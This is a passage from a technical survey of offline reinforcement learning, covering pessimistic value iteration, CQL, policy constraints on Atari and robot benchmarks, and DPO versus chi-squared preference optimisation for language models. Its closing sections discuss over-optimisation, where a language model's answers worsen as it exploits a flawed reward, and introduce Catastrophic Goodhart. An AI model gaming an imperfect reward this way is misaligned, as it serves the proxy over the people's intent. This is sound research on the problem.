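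Their algorithm is Variance-Aware Pessimistic Value Iteration. It uses two independent sets of episodes, which a user can obtain by splitting the log, and works backwards from the last decision:

1. On one set, it fits the next state's value and the square of that value to the features. The predicted square minus the squared prediction estimates the variance, and the algorithm raises any estimate below 1 to 1.
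2. On the other set, it fits Q-values by least squares, dividing each record's squared error by the estimated variance σ².
3. It subtracts a penalty proportional to √(d φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), plus a term that shrinks as 1/K for K episodes, where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ/σ² over the records plus a small constant matrix.
4. It picks the action with the highest result and passes that value to the previous step.

A record with a standard deviation of 12 gets 1/144 of the weight of a record with a standard deviation of 1. If every pair has its own feature, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is essentially σ²/n, so the penalty is proportional to the standard error. With shared features, the penalty is large when the log contains little reliable information about similar pairs.

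Yin and colleagues' bound on the loss is smaller than Jin and colleagues' bound for linear problems by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, and it depends less on the number of decisions, H. But they assume that the log covers every direction in the feature space, which is a stronger requirement than covering one good policy. Their bound also includes a remainder of 2H⁴√d/K, where K is the number of episodes in the log. With 18 decisions and ten features, this remainder stays above 1 until the log has about 664,000 episodes.

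The weighting would not help with sepsis. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the variance of the next state's value never exceeds 0.25, so the algorithm raises every variance estimate to its minimum of 1 and all records get equal weight. Yin and colleagues say they use this minimum only for technical reasons, so in practice a user could lower it. The linear assumption is a more serious risk. If two drugs interact in a way the features don't capture, the value estimate for the combination can be wrong even though its penalty is small.

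### When the best action is the noisy one

The earlier comparison of unequal variances had mean rewards of −1 and 1, standard deviations of 1 and 12, and 100 records. The table gives the chance that each rule chooses the better action. The variance-based rule uses the known standard deviations to subtract two standard errors from each action's estimated value. The other pessimistic rule subtracts 24/√n from every estimate, as if every action had a standard deviation of 12.

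| Better action's share of the log | Noisy action | Greedy | Same width for equal counts | Variance-based width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Better | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | Worse | 94% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | Better | 94% | 100% | 53% |
| 90% | Worse | 70% | 97% | 99% |

In the top row, the variance-based rule lowers the better action's estimate by 7.6 and the worse one's by only 0.2. The rule therefore usually picks the steady, worse action until the log contains enough samples of the better one. With 975 records, a greedy step picks the better action 95% of the time, while the variance-based rule picks it only 38% of the time and needs about 4,640 records to reach 95%.

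The failure in the third row is more surprising. The better action supplies 90 of the 100 records, yet the variance-based rule chooses a rare, worse action in almost half of logs, because ten steady rewards give a narrower width than ninety noisy ones. On average, the resulting policy is worth 0.74 less than the behaviour policy, while reroute(0.5, 1.5) produces one worth 0.09 more. The theory allows this loss, since twice the best action's width is 5.1 and the actions differ by only 2. The variance-based rule does very well when the best action's rewards are steady. In the second row, it selects a rare good action that the rule using the cruder width almost always rejects.

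### When greedy and optimistic rules do better

Xiao and colleagues compare three rules for a one-state problem. All of them take the action with the highest average plus α/√n, where α is negative for the pessimistic rule, zero for the greedy rule and positive for the optimistic rule. Optimism seems a strange choice when the learner can't test an uncertain action, but a mirrored pair of problems shows when it works. One action has 900 records and the other has 10, the means are 0.9 and 0.5, both standard deviations are 1, and the adjustment is two standard errors. The chances of choosing the better action are:

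| Better action | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common one | 99.9% | 90% | 30% |
| The rare one | 30% | 90% | 99.9% |

If both problems are equally likely, the greedy rule loses the least on average. Pessimism loses less only if the common action is better at least 85% of the time. That may well be true of doctors, but it is an assumption about the people who produced the log, and the learner's widths do not show whether it holds.

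Xiao and colleagues prove that all three rules are optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The best action may be the one with the fewest records, so no rule can guarantee a loss much below 1/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest number of records for any action. They also prove that for any rule, there is a problem where another rule with a good worst case has a loss smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

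With many actions, pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records. Optimism does well if all the actions worse than some good action have many records, because it can then eliminate them. Xiao and colleagues' limit for the greedy rule is small only when both conditions hold for the same good action, in which case pessimism and optimism also do well.

The condition that favours pessimism is easier to meet. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the rest have one each, pessimism has a lower upper limit on loss than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. Because these limits don't show the actual losses, Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. With 100 actions, pessimism performed best when the behaviour policy concentrated on the best or tenth-best action, while optimism performed best when the policy rarely tried the top actions and sampled the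 others evenly. When coverage was chosen at random, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

They also propose judging each rule by its loss divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, a criterion that favours pessimism. On this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the other rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the criterion gives losses more weight when the log covers the best action well, so it builds in the condition that suits pessimism.

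*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives a different, Bayesian argument for the greedy rule. It proves that if the learner has a correct prior distribution over possible problems, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean gives the smallest average loss, so no pessimistic rule can do better on that measure.

Unlike the greedy rule that fails in the eleven-action example, this one uses a posterior mean, which already discounts small samples. Suppose each action's mean has a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. A rare action that averages 1.0 over ten records has a posterior mean of 0.74, while a common action that averages 0.9 over 900 records has one of 0.90. The learner therefore keeps the common action without subtracting any width. If the prior is wrong, or if the user cares more about the worst logs than about the average, the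 proof no longer settles the choice.

### Conservative Q-Learning

A neural network provides neither counts nor reliable confidence widths. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier attempts to estimate a network's uncertainty had generally not worked well offline. Their method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), builds pessimism into the training objective instead. The network minimises

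α [ Σₐ μ(a|s) Q(s,a) − Σₐ β(a|s) Q(s,a) ] + ½ (temporal-difference error)²

averaged over the log, where μ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimates. The first sum pushes those estimates down, and the second pushes up the estimates for actions in the log. The program can compute the second sum from the logged actions themselves, so it doesn't need a separate model of β.

In the most widely tested version, μ(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). For the lucky sepsis log, vasopressors get a weight of 37% but make up only 5% of the logged actions, so training pushes their estimate down. Fluids get a weight of 23% and make up 60% of the logged actions, so training pushes their estimate up. Both treatments together get a weight of 25%, the same as their share of the log, so the penalty doesn't change that estimate.

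If the estimates are stored in a table and μ equals the new policy π, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target − α [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

The estimate falls for actions that π takes more often than β and rises for the others. Individual estimates can therefore be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove instead that, for a large enough α, the average under π is a lower bound on the policy's value. The average penalty in a state is

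α Σₐ π(a|s) [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1] = α χ²(π‖β)

which is α times the chi-squared divergence that determined the variance of the improvement penalty earlier. CQL's penalty therefore measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the log's. It does not measure how many records an action has or how noisy its rewards are.

In the sepsis state, α = 0.25 gives a policy that raises the probability of vasopressors from 5% to about 10% and of both treatments together from 25% to about 30%. The policy's true value is 0.512. With a thousand times more data and the same averages, the same α would give the same policy, even though the evidence for vasopressors would be overwhelming. A confidence width, by contrast, would shrink by a factor of about 32.

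The method accounts for the number of records only through the choice of α. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a smaller α is enough when the log is larger, and their safe-improvement guarantee includes the number of records in each state. But their program used fixed values of α for problems with a short list of actions and tuned α automatically for continuous ones. To check whether the estimates were pessimistic, they compared the network's predicted values with the returns the policies earned. The predictions were too low on all three tasks, as intended, while taking the lowest estimate from several networks still tended to overestimate.

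CQL also treats a noisy action and a steady one alike if they have the same average and frequency. It therefore avoids the larger penalty that a variance-based width puts on a noisy best action, but it gives no extra protection against a rare action whose high average came from a few lucky rewards.

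## Constraints with neural networks: results on Atari and control tasks

In video games and robot simulations, states almost never recur, so neural networks must estimate both β and the Q-values. The standard-error formulas no longer describe the networks' errors, and the evidence for constraining the policy comes mainly from experiments.

### Learning from human Atari play

Sarafian and colleagues tested reroute on logs of volunteers playing four Atari games, with roughly 1,000 episodes per game. One network learned β by predicting the player's action from the screen. A second network learned Q-values by fitting the returns that followed each action, so its estimates include the mixing error from pooling players of different skill.

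Sarafian and colleagues describe how they repaired the log in an earlier version of the paper. It didn't mark when a player lost a life, so they reconstructed this from the life icons on the screen. They also shifted the rewards and actions by about two frames to match the pictures. To stop the networks from memorising the log, they used dropout, randomly hiding a quarter of the inputs and half of the last-layer features during training. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the Q-values rank actions by roughly how many rewards follow, while the final scores are measured in points.

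During play, the program computed the reroute and total-variation (TV) policies for each screen, but the PPO policy needed further training. Sarafian and colleagues also tried Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which learns almost entirely off-policy and adds a term that favours the players' actions. "Cloning" in the table means playing the estimated β unchanged.

| Policy | Ms. Pac-Man | Qbert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
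|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Cloning | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| Reroute(0.5, 1.5) | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| Reroute(0.25, 1.75) | 1,638 | 13,254 | 2,431 | 682 |
| Reroute(0, 2) | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| TV(0.25) | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
| PPO(0.5) | 1,528 | 14,089 | 388 | 547 |
| DQfD | 83 | 1,404 | 1,315 | 402 |

Reroute(0.5, 1.5) beat cloning in all four games, by 2%, 42%, 35% and 5%. Sarafian and colleagues describe its performance as the best overall, but the looser reroute(0.25, 1.75) also beat cloning in every game and outscored reroute(0.5, 1.5) in three of them.

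### What each limit contributed

The three reroute settings multiply the top-ranked half of β's probability by 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and the bottom half by 0.5, 0.25 and 0, respectively. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score fell from 2,431 with the second setting to 473 with the third. The loss of the bottom-ranked actions is the likelier cause, since the multiplier for the top half rose only slightly. Sarafian and colleagues give the same explanation and conclude that c_min should be above zero.

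Suppose a character can leave a platform only by taking a certain action, which people took there 40% of the time, but the network wrongly ranks that action in the bottom half. With c_min = 0, the program never takes the action, so the character never leaves. With c_min = 0.25, the program takes it 10% of the time, so the character leaves after about ten decisions if it can wait on the platform.

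In Qbert, the score rose each time the limits loosened, which suggests that the bottom-ranked actions there were mistakes. TV(0.25) scored far below cloning, even though it removes at most the bottom quarter of β's probability, less than reroute(0, 2) removes from the same ranking. Dropping actions can't easily explain that loss. The likelier cause is that TV gives all the probability it moves to the top-ranked action, however rarely people took it. The Qbert scores therefore support an upper limit on the ratio, and the Montezuma scores support a lower limit.

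The evidence is weak, though. The scores have no error bars, and those of the four best policies in Space Invaders are within 5% of one another. Reroute(0.5, 1.5) beat cloning in all four games, but this would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to win each game. The table also has no row for a greedy step, so it doesn't show how much the caps help. DQfD did badly, which Sarafian and colleagues take as evidence that a policy learned from a fixed log must stay near β. But they trained DQfD without dropout, so overfitting may explain part of its low scores.

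In Ms. Pac-Man, the best policy scored only 54% of the human average. Reroute improved on the cloned network, but that network imitated the players poorly, so replacing the players with the improved policy would have lowered performance. A step that is safe relative to an estimated β may therefore not be safe relative to the true β.

Sarafian and colleagues also trained reroute online on 12 Atari games, using the looser limits and occasional greedy choices described earlier. One game was a tie, and of the other 11, reroute won seven against their own version of Ape-X, a greedy Q-learning system with many parallel players, and nine against published scores for Rainbow, another Q-learning system. The Rainbow comparison is weak evidence about the cap's effect, because their greedy Ape-X also beat Rainbow in eight of those games. Against Ape-X, reroute doubled the score in Seaquest (26,964 to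 12,921) but scored little more than a quarter as much in Berzerk (12,159 to 43,868).

### Staying close to β or only within the log

Many later methods impose a **distribution constraint**, which keeps π close to β in every state. A typical version maximises

estimated return − α × (average divergence of π from β)

with the same α everywhere. A **support constraint** only forbids actions that β never takes, and lets the learner choose freely among the others. Reroute is a distribution constraint, but with c_min = 0 and no upper limit it would become a support constraint.

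A support constraint keeps the policy from relying on values that a network extrapolates for actions absent from the log, but it does not address sampling error. In the eleven-action example, the log contains every action, so a support constraint allows the greedy step, which loses about a quarter of the behaviour policy's value.

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, is a simple distribution constraint for continuous actions. It trains a policy that gives one action per state, π(s). For a one-dimensional action, it minimises the average over the log of

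−α Q̄(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and Q̄ is the estimated Q-value divided by its average size, so that α doesn't depend on the units of reward. Choi and colleagues prove that the squared term equals the squared distance from the *mean* logged action in that state, plus a constant. In the earlier example of two drivers who pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the mean action steers straight at it. The squared term is 1.01 for hitting the obstacle and 2.01 for copying either driver, so only the estimated Q-values can prevent a crash.

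Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values using only the actions in the log, so this step does not rely on the network's estimates for unlogged actions. It then trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by exp(hA), where A is the estimated advantage and h is a constant. Without limits on the network or the weights, this gives the exponential rule for KL(π‖β) described earlier, with λ = 1/h. IQL can therefore favour the better of the two drivers, but a very rare action needs a very large weight to become common.

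BEAR (2019) is meant to impose a support constraint by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy between π and β, a measure of how much two distributions differ that can be estimated from samples of each. In principle, this lets π concentrate on a few good logged actions without matching how often β took them.

### Logs that are consistent in some states and varied in others

Staying close to β hurts performance most when β is worth copying in some states but not in others. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call logs from such a policy **heteroskedastic** in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, borrowing a statistical term for data whose variability is uneven. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. A good policy should copy the drivers at the light but be selective about which ones it copies when merging.

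Singh and colleagues built a 24 × 16 maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, the behavior policy β always moves toward the goal. In the rooms, it moves away from the goal about 80% of the time and splits the rest among the other four actions, so it takes the correct one roughly 5% of the time. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and a weighted-imitation method failed at every constraint strength they tried. Strong constraints made the agent reproduce the aimless movement in the rooms, while weak ones let it hit the hallway walls.

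Under the exponential rule, lowering the risk of hitting a wall also makes the agent less likely to take the right action in a room. To raise the right action's probability from 5% to 90%, the rule must multiply its weight by 171 relative to the other actions. Suppose the network mistakenly rates a move into a hallway wall just as highly, and estimates its probability under β as 0.1%. The same factor raises that probability to about 15%, which gives the agent a 79% chance of hitting a wall at least once in ten hallway moves. Halving the exponent reduces this risk to 12%, but the agent then takes the right action in a room only 41% of the time.

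Singh and colleagues measure the unevenness of a log by

C = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²]

where s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn independently from those that π visits, D is the divergence of π from β, and μ is the state's share of the log. This is twice the variance of √(D/μ). If π visits two states equally often, each supplies half the log, and D is 2 in one and 0 in the other, then C is 2. If D is 2 in both, C is zero, although π departs further from β overall.

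They prove that a larger C requires a larger α to keep the possible loss within a chosen margin, and that a larger α lowers the limit on how much the policy can improve. The term containing C shrinks as the log grows, so the result matters most for small logs.

Their remedy, ReDS, changes one part of CQL. Ordinary CQL pushes down the values of actions that π is likely to take and pushes up the values of logged actions, including the bad ones. ReDS trains an extra policy, ρ, to imitate logged actions with *low* estimated advantages, and pushes down the values of actions drawn from an equal mixture of π and ρ. This offsets some of the upward push on bad logged actions.

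Suppose that in one room of a maze, π assigns a probability of 90% to the right action and 2.5% to each of the other four. With its penalty set to α, CQL lowers the estimate for the right action by 17α and raises the estimate for the common wrong action by 0.97α. If ρ is proportional to β/π, as in the theory behind ReDS, ReDS lowers the first estimate by 8α and raises the second by 0.46α. In this example, ReDS roughly halves the bias against the right action but doesn't remove it, and Singh and colleagues describe their support constraint as approximate. ReDS reached the goal of the maze 80% of the time.

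The table gives their results for a simulated four-legged robot in larger mazes and for robot arms that handle objects. "Spread" is the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a CQL policy and β, and is used as a practical substitute for C. In the "noisy" logs, the amount of randomness varies across the maze, while in the "biased" logs β favours particular behaviour in particular regions.

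| Task | Spread | IQL | CQL | CQL with ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 18 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 9 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 18 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 9 | 41 | 50 | 45 |
| Pick and place | 49 | – | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 8 | – | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 60 | – | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS clearly helped when the spread was 18 or more, but not when it was 9 or less. The standard maze logs have a spread of 2, which may explain why distribution constraints had looked sufficient. But switching to a support constraint doesn't always work. BEAR scored zero on both large-maze logs, and EDAC, which Singh and colleagues also class as a support constraint, scored zero on all four maze logs.

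These scores are higher than a user with only a log could expect, because Singh and colleagues tested each method's network in the environment at several points during training and reported the best version. They also designed the maze logs to be difficult for distribution constraints. On six standard walking and running logs, where they expected no benefit from ReDS, it still scored a total of 550 compared with CQL's 524, so some of its advantage may have another cause.

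### A budget for departures

Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, limit how many times a policy may depart from β in an episode, rather than how far it may depart in each state. The policy starts with a budget of B departures and follows β the rest of the time. Their algorithm, BCOL, learns a separate value for every remaining budget b:

V(s,b) = max{ maxₐ Q(s, b − 1, a), Σₐ β(a|s) Q(s, b, a) }

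The left-hand option uses one departure from β now, and the right-hand option follows β and saves the departure. When b is zero, only the right-hand option is available. Suppose one departure is left, and using it now would gain 0.02. Using it in a later state would gain 0.10, but the policy reaches that state only half the time, so saving the departure gains 0.05 on average. The program therefore follows β for now.

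A budget reduces the chance that errors accumulate. In the earlier calculation, a policy that erred in 5% of states had a 60% chance of at least one error in 18 decisions. With only two departures, the chance is just under 10%. That figure assumes the departures happen in typical states, but BCOL makes them where the estimated gain is largest, and overestimates are more common there. The budget also doesn't restrict how rare the chosen action may be, so one departure can switch entirely to an action that the log lacks. Reroute keeps each change small but allows one at every decision, so errors can still accumulate.

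The policy can't exceed its budget when it runs, whereas a penalty during training doesn't strictly limit the final policy. If β is unknown, however, the policy has to follow a cloned network instead, which has the same problem as in Ms. Pac-Man.

Liu and colleagues compared BCOL with other methods on D4RL, a set of benchmark logs for simulated robots. The table averages each method's scores over nine locomotion logs, where robots walk, run or hop, and six maze logs. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

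| Method | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 52 | 17 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 74 | 22 |
| One improvement step from β | 80 | 21 |
| TD3+BC | 74 | 28 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 |
| CQL | 79 | 59 |
| BCOL, best version | 83 | 66 |
| RAMBO | 84 | 11 |
| ARMOR | 88 | – |

Liu and colleagues say that BCOL beats earlier methods on both groups of tasks, but their table shows higher locomotion averages for RAMBO and ARMOR, which learn a model of the environment. BCOL's maze average is only three points above IQL's. They also chose BCOL's settings based on overall performance on these tasks, though they note that the other methods' settings were chosen in similar ways.

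In the ablations, performance dropped sharply without the budget. It also dropped when the program used the budget at random moments, so the choice of when to depart matters. On the locomotion tasks, a budget of ten departures in 1,000 steps was enough to beat most earlier methods, and a single departure gave results comparable to IQL's.

Such a small budget can work only if following β is already a good strategy. Cloning the best tenth of the locomotion episodes matches TD3+BC without estimating any Q-values. The mazes are a harder test because their logs contain few or no nearly optimal episodes, so a learner must combine parts of different episodes.

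### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Some of these benchmark scores don't depend on correct rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues trained ATAC, a pessimistic offline algorithm, on logs of a simulated hopping robot. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards' negatives. The resulting policies often did much better than β and its clone, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The policies also kept the robot upright for longer. Li and colleagues found similar effects with IQL, CQL and other algorithms on dozens of logs.

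They attribute the effect to pessimism combined with a bias in how people record data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that lead to situations outside the log, and a recording often stops when something goes wrong. Suppose every logged reward is zero, but rewards can range from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the worst possible return is −100, and the learner assigns that value to whatever follows the end of a record. An episode that ends in a fall after 20 steps is then worth −82, while one that lasts 1,000 steps is worth −0.004. The learner therefore chooses actions that keep it upright, even though the logged rewards are the same whether it falls or not.

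Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid where a key is worth +1 and lava is worth −1. Episodes that touched the lava stopped early, and an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward and learned the same policy each time. Cloning failed because it copied the logged actions regardless of where they led.

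"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best policy, even when trained on wrong rewards, if the log has a "positive bias". A log has this bias if any policy that stays within it and does well on the wrong rewards also does well on the true ones. A log from an optimal policy meets the condition, because the only way to stay within it is to act optimally. But a log can be biased the other way, and then even correct rewards may not produce the intended behaviour. For example, a hospital stay ends when a patient dies or recovers and goes home, so a learner that prefers long episodes could come to prefer long stays.

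Collecting varied data, as is usually advised, can improve the best policy a learner could find. But the log then covers more policies, so the choice among them depends more on accurate rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones. The difference in scores indicates how much the algorithm gained from the rewards.

### One improvement step or several

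With the log of human Atari play, Sarafian and colleagues improved β only once. In the D4RL comparison, a single improvement step does well on locomotion but poorly in the mazes. (This means one round of improvement during training. Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may still be far from β in many states.)

One step of policy improvement may not be enough, for example in a maze where the agent must turn correctly at five junctions in a row to get a reward of 1. If β turns correctly 10% of the time at each junction, it completes the last four with a probability of 0.0001, so the Q-values of the correct and wrong first turns differ by only 0.0001. In 1,000 visits to the first junction, β turns correctly about 100 times, and there is only a 1% chance that any of those attempts reached the goal. Repeated improvement can start from the last junction, where the Q-values differ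 by 1. Once the policy turns correctly there, the difference at the previous junction also becomes 1, and so on back to the start.

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues tested an intermediate approach on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They train a sequence of K policies. The first stays near the logged actions, as in TD3+BC, and each later policy stays near the one before it. Only the last policy acts in the environment. Each policy takes an equal share, T/K, of a total step size T. With K = 1, the method is TD3+BC with α = 2T.

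Several small steps can reach policies that a single step of any size cannot. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the learner starts with the two-dimensional action (1, 1) and tries to minimise ½x₁² + x₂². One step of size h leads to (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)), and two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step must have size 3 to bring the first coordinate to 1/4, but the second coordinate is then 1/7 instead of 1/9.

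These are their average scores over the nine logs, with four training runs for each setting:

| Total step size T | TD3+BC | Two policies | Three policies | Four policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

The number of policies hardly matters when the steps are small, but longer chains do much better when the steps are larger. Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between these ranges after seeing the results. A wider range of workable settings is useful offline, because a user who can't test policies can't easily find the best T.

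The gain may not come from moving the reference policy. With T = 4 and four policies, the first policy takes a step of only 1, within the range where TD3+BC works well. That policy also supplies the next actions for the temporal-difference updates, so the chain learns its Q-values from a more cautious policy than TD3+BC does at the same T. When Choi and colleagues instead kept the later policies near the first one, the average score was 0.73 points higher, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. The later policies contribute in the middle range, where the last one scored 9 points more than the first on average, but they added nothing for T between 12 and 20.

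Longer chains can also hurt performance. Choi and colleagues repeated the test with IQL's value estimates, which don't depend on the policy being trained. On expert logs for two of the robots, with T = 1.5, a single step of weighted imitation kept its high score, while the scores of longer chains collapsed.

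## Rare answers and rare words in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a fixed log in which each record holds a prompt, two sampled answers, and a label for the answer that a person or another model preferred. The prompt is the state and a whole answer is the action. Each record involves only one decision, so errors can't spread from later states to earlier ones. But a model can produce far more answers than any log contains, so nearly every action is rare or missing.

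### From comparisons to a policy

The log contains no numerical rewards. The usual way to recover them is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that answer a beats answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is an answer's reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons, then train the language model π to maximise the average of r̂ minus λ KL(π‖β). The reference model β is the version they start from, and in the simplest case it also generated the logged answers. The best policy follows the exponential rule described earlier, π = β exp(r̂/λ)/Z.

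*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to skip the reward model. Rearranging the exponential rule gives r̂ = λ log(π/β) + λ log Z, and Z cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the language model itself to maximise, over the logged pairs,

log σ( λ log[π(a⁺)/β(a⁺)] − λ log[π(a⁻)/β(a⁻)] )

where a⁺ is the preferred answer and a⁻ the rejected one.

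This objective depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two logged answers. Suppose both start at 1%. Raising the preferred answer to 10% and leaving the rejected one at 1% gives the same score as lowering them to 0.5% and 0.05%. In the second case, 1.45 percentage points of probability go to other answers, which this comparison does not evaluate. The objective also keeps rising as the ratio grows, so a single comparison can keep increasing the ratio for as long as training continues.

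The result, which developers call over-optimisation, is that the training objective keeps improving while the answers get worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether its method has this problem and whether a slight drop in one of its results was an example of it.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate the problem with one prompt and four answers. The table shows their example for a log of 100 comparisons and λ = 0.1. The learner knows that one of the two rare answers, B or C, has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but not which. In about 13% of logs, neither appears in any comparison, so the learner can't tell from the log which is better. Suppose the learner guesses wrong.

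| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| D | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | | | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO multiplies the probability of C by about 120, although the log contains no evidence for C. Both answers in the log become less likely, and the new policy is worse than the reference model.

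The last column shows **chi-squared preference optimisation**, or χPO, which Huang and colleagues propose as a remedy. It changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π/β, χPO uses z + log z. This is equivalent to a penalty of

λ [ ½ χ²(π‖β) + KL(π‖β) ]

The chi-squared part heavily penalizes large probability ratios. On its own, it could set some probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the rearrangement behind DPO, so Huang and colleagues keep the KL part to prevent zero probabilities. They also clip the difference between the two answers' terms so that its absolute value is at most twice the largest possible reward.

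The difference is greatest for very rare answers. If one such answer has an estimated reward of 1 and all the others 0, the KL rule with λ = 0.1 multiplies its probability by about 22,000, while χPO multiplies it by about 9. In general, the largest such factor grows exponentially with R/λ under the KL rule and linearly under χPO, where R is the largest reward.

A better λ would help DPO in the four-answer example. DPO averages 0.42 at its best λ, about 0.22, compared with 0.48 for χPO at a λ of about 0.07. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate problem in which DPO fails at every λ.

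The example also depends on the learner guessing wrong. If it guessed right, DPO at λ = 0.1 would average 0.80 and χPO only 0.50. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, DPO averages 0.50 and χPO 0.48. Here the chi-squared penalty limits the harm from a wrong guess but doesn't raise the average. The penalty would raise the average if most rare answers were worse than the common ones, which is plausible for a model that already writes fairly well.

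### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO falls short of any chosen policy π* by at most about

V e^(2R) √( C* log(|Π|/δ) / n )

if λ is set correctly for that policy. Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from, V limits the reward differences that those policies imply, and C* = 1 + χ²(π*‖β) measures how well the log covers π*. Always giving answer A has a C* of 2, and always giving B has a C* of 200, so the bound is ten times larger for B. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy available, even when the comparison is with A. Because C* is 1 for the reference model itself, a large enough log also ensures that χPO does little worse than the model it started from.

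The right λ depends on C*, which the learner doesn't know. Choosing λ without C* still works, but the bound then contains C* instead of √C*. The factor e^(2R) is also large when rewards vary widely, rising from about 7 for R = 1 to 22,000 for R = 5. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, where a much better answer wins nearly every comparison, so the comparisons provide little information about how much better it is.

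Long answers are also difficult because squared probability ratios multiply over tokens (word fragments), as they did over decisions earlier. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, C* is about 17,000 for a 200-token answer.

The guarantee also assumes that each answer has a single reward, but people's preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Huang and colleagues prove that when such preferences are possible, good coverage of one good policy is no longer enough for any algorithm.

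### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on TL;DR, a summarisation task, with a model of about one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the win rates over three training runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the log.

| λ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
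| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The two methods are indistinguishable in the first row, which is the standard setup for DPO. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a weak penalty and long training. Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up, because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the same λ restrains it more. The best setting for each method gives nearly the same win rate, so a developer who can test several settings would gain little from χPO in this experiment. χPO would help a developer who must choose λ and the length of training without testing to avoid a very poor result.

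### When the reward itself is wrong

More comparisons reduce the errors described so far. A reward model can also have errors that more data of the same kind won't fix, for example because the people who labelled the answers favour confident ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty limits the harm from such errors. It writes the estimated reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

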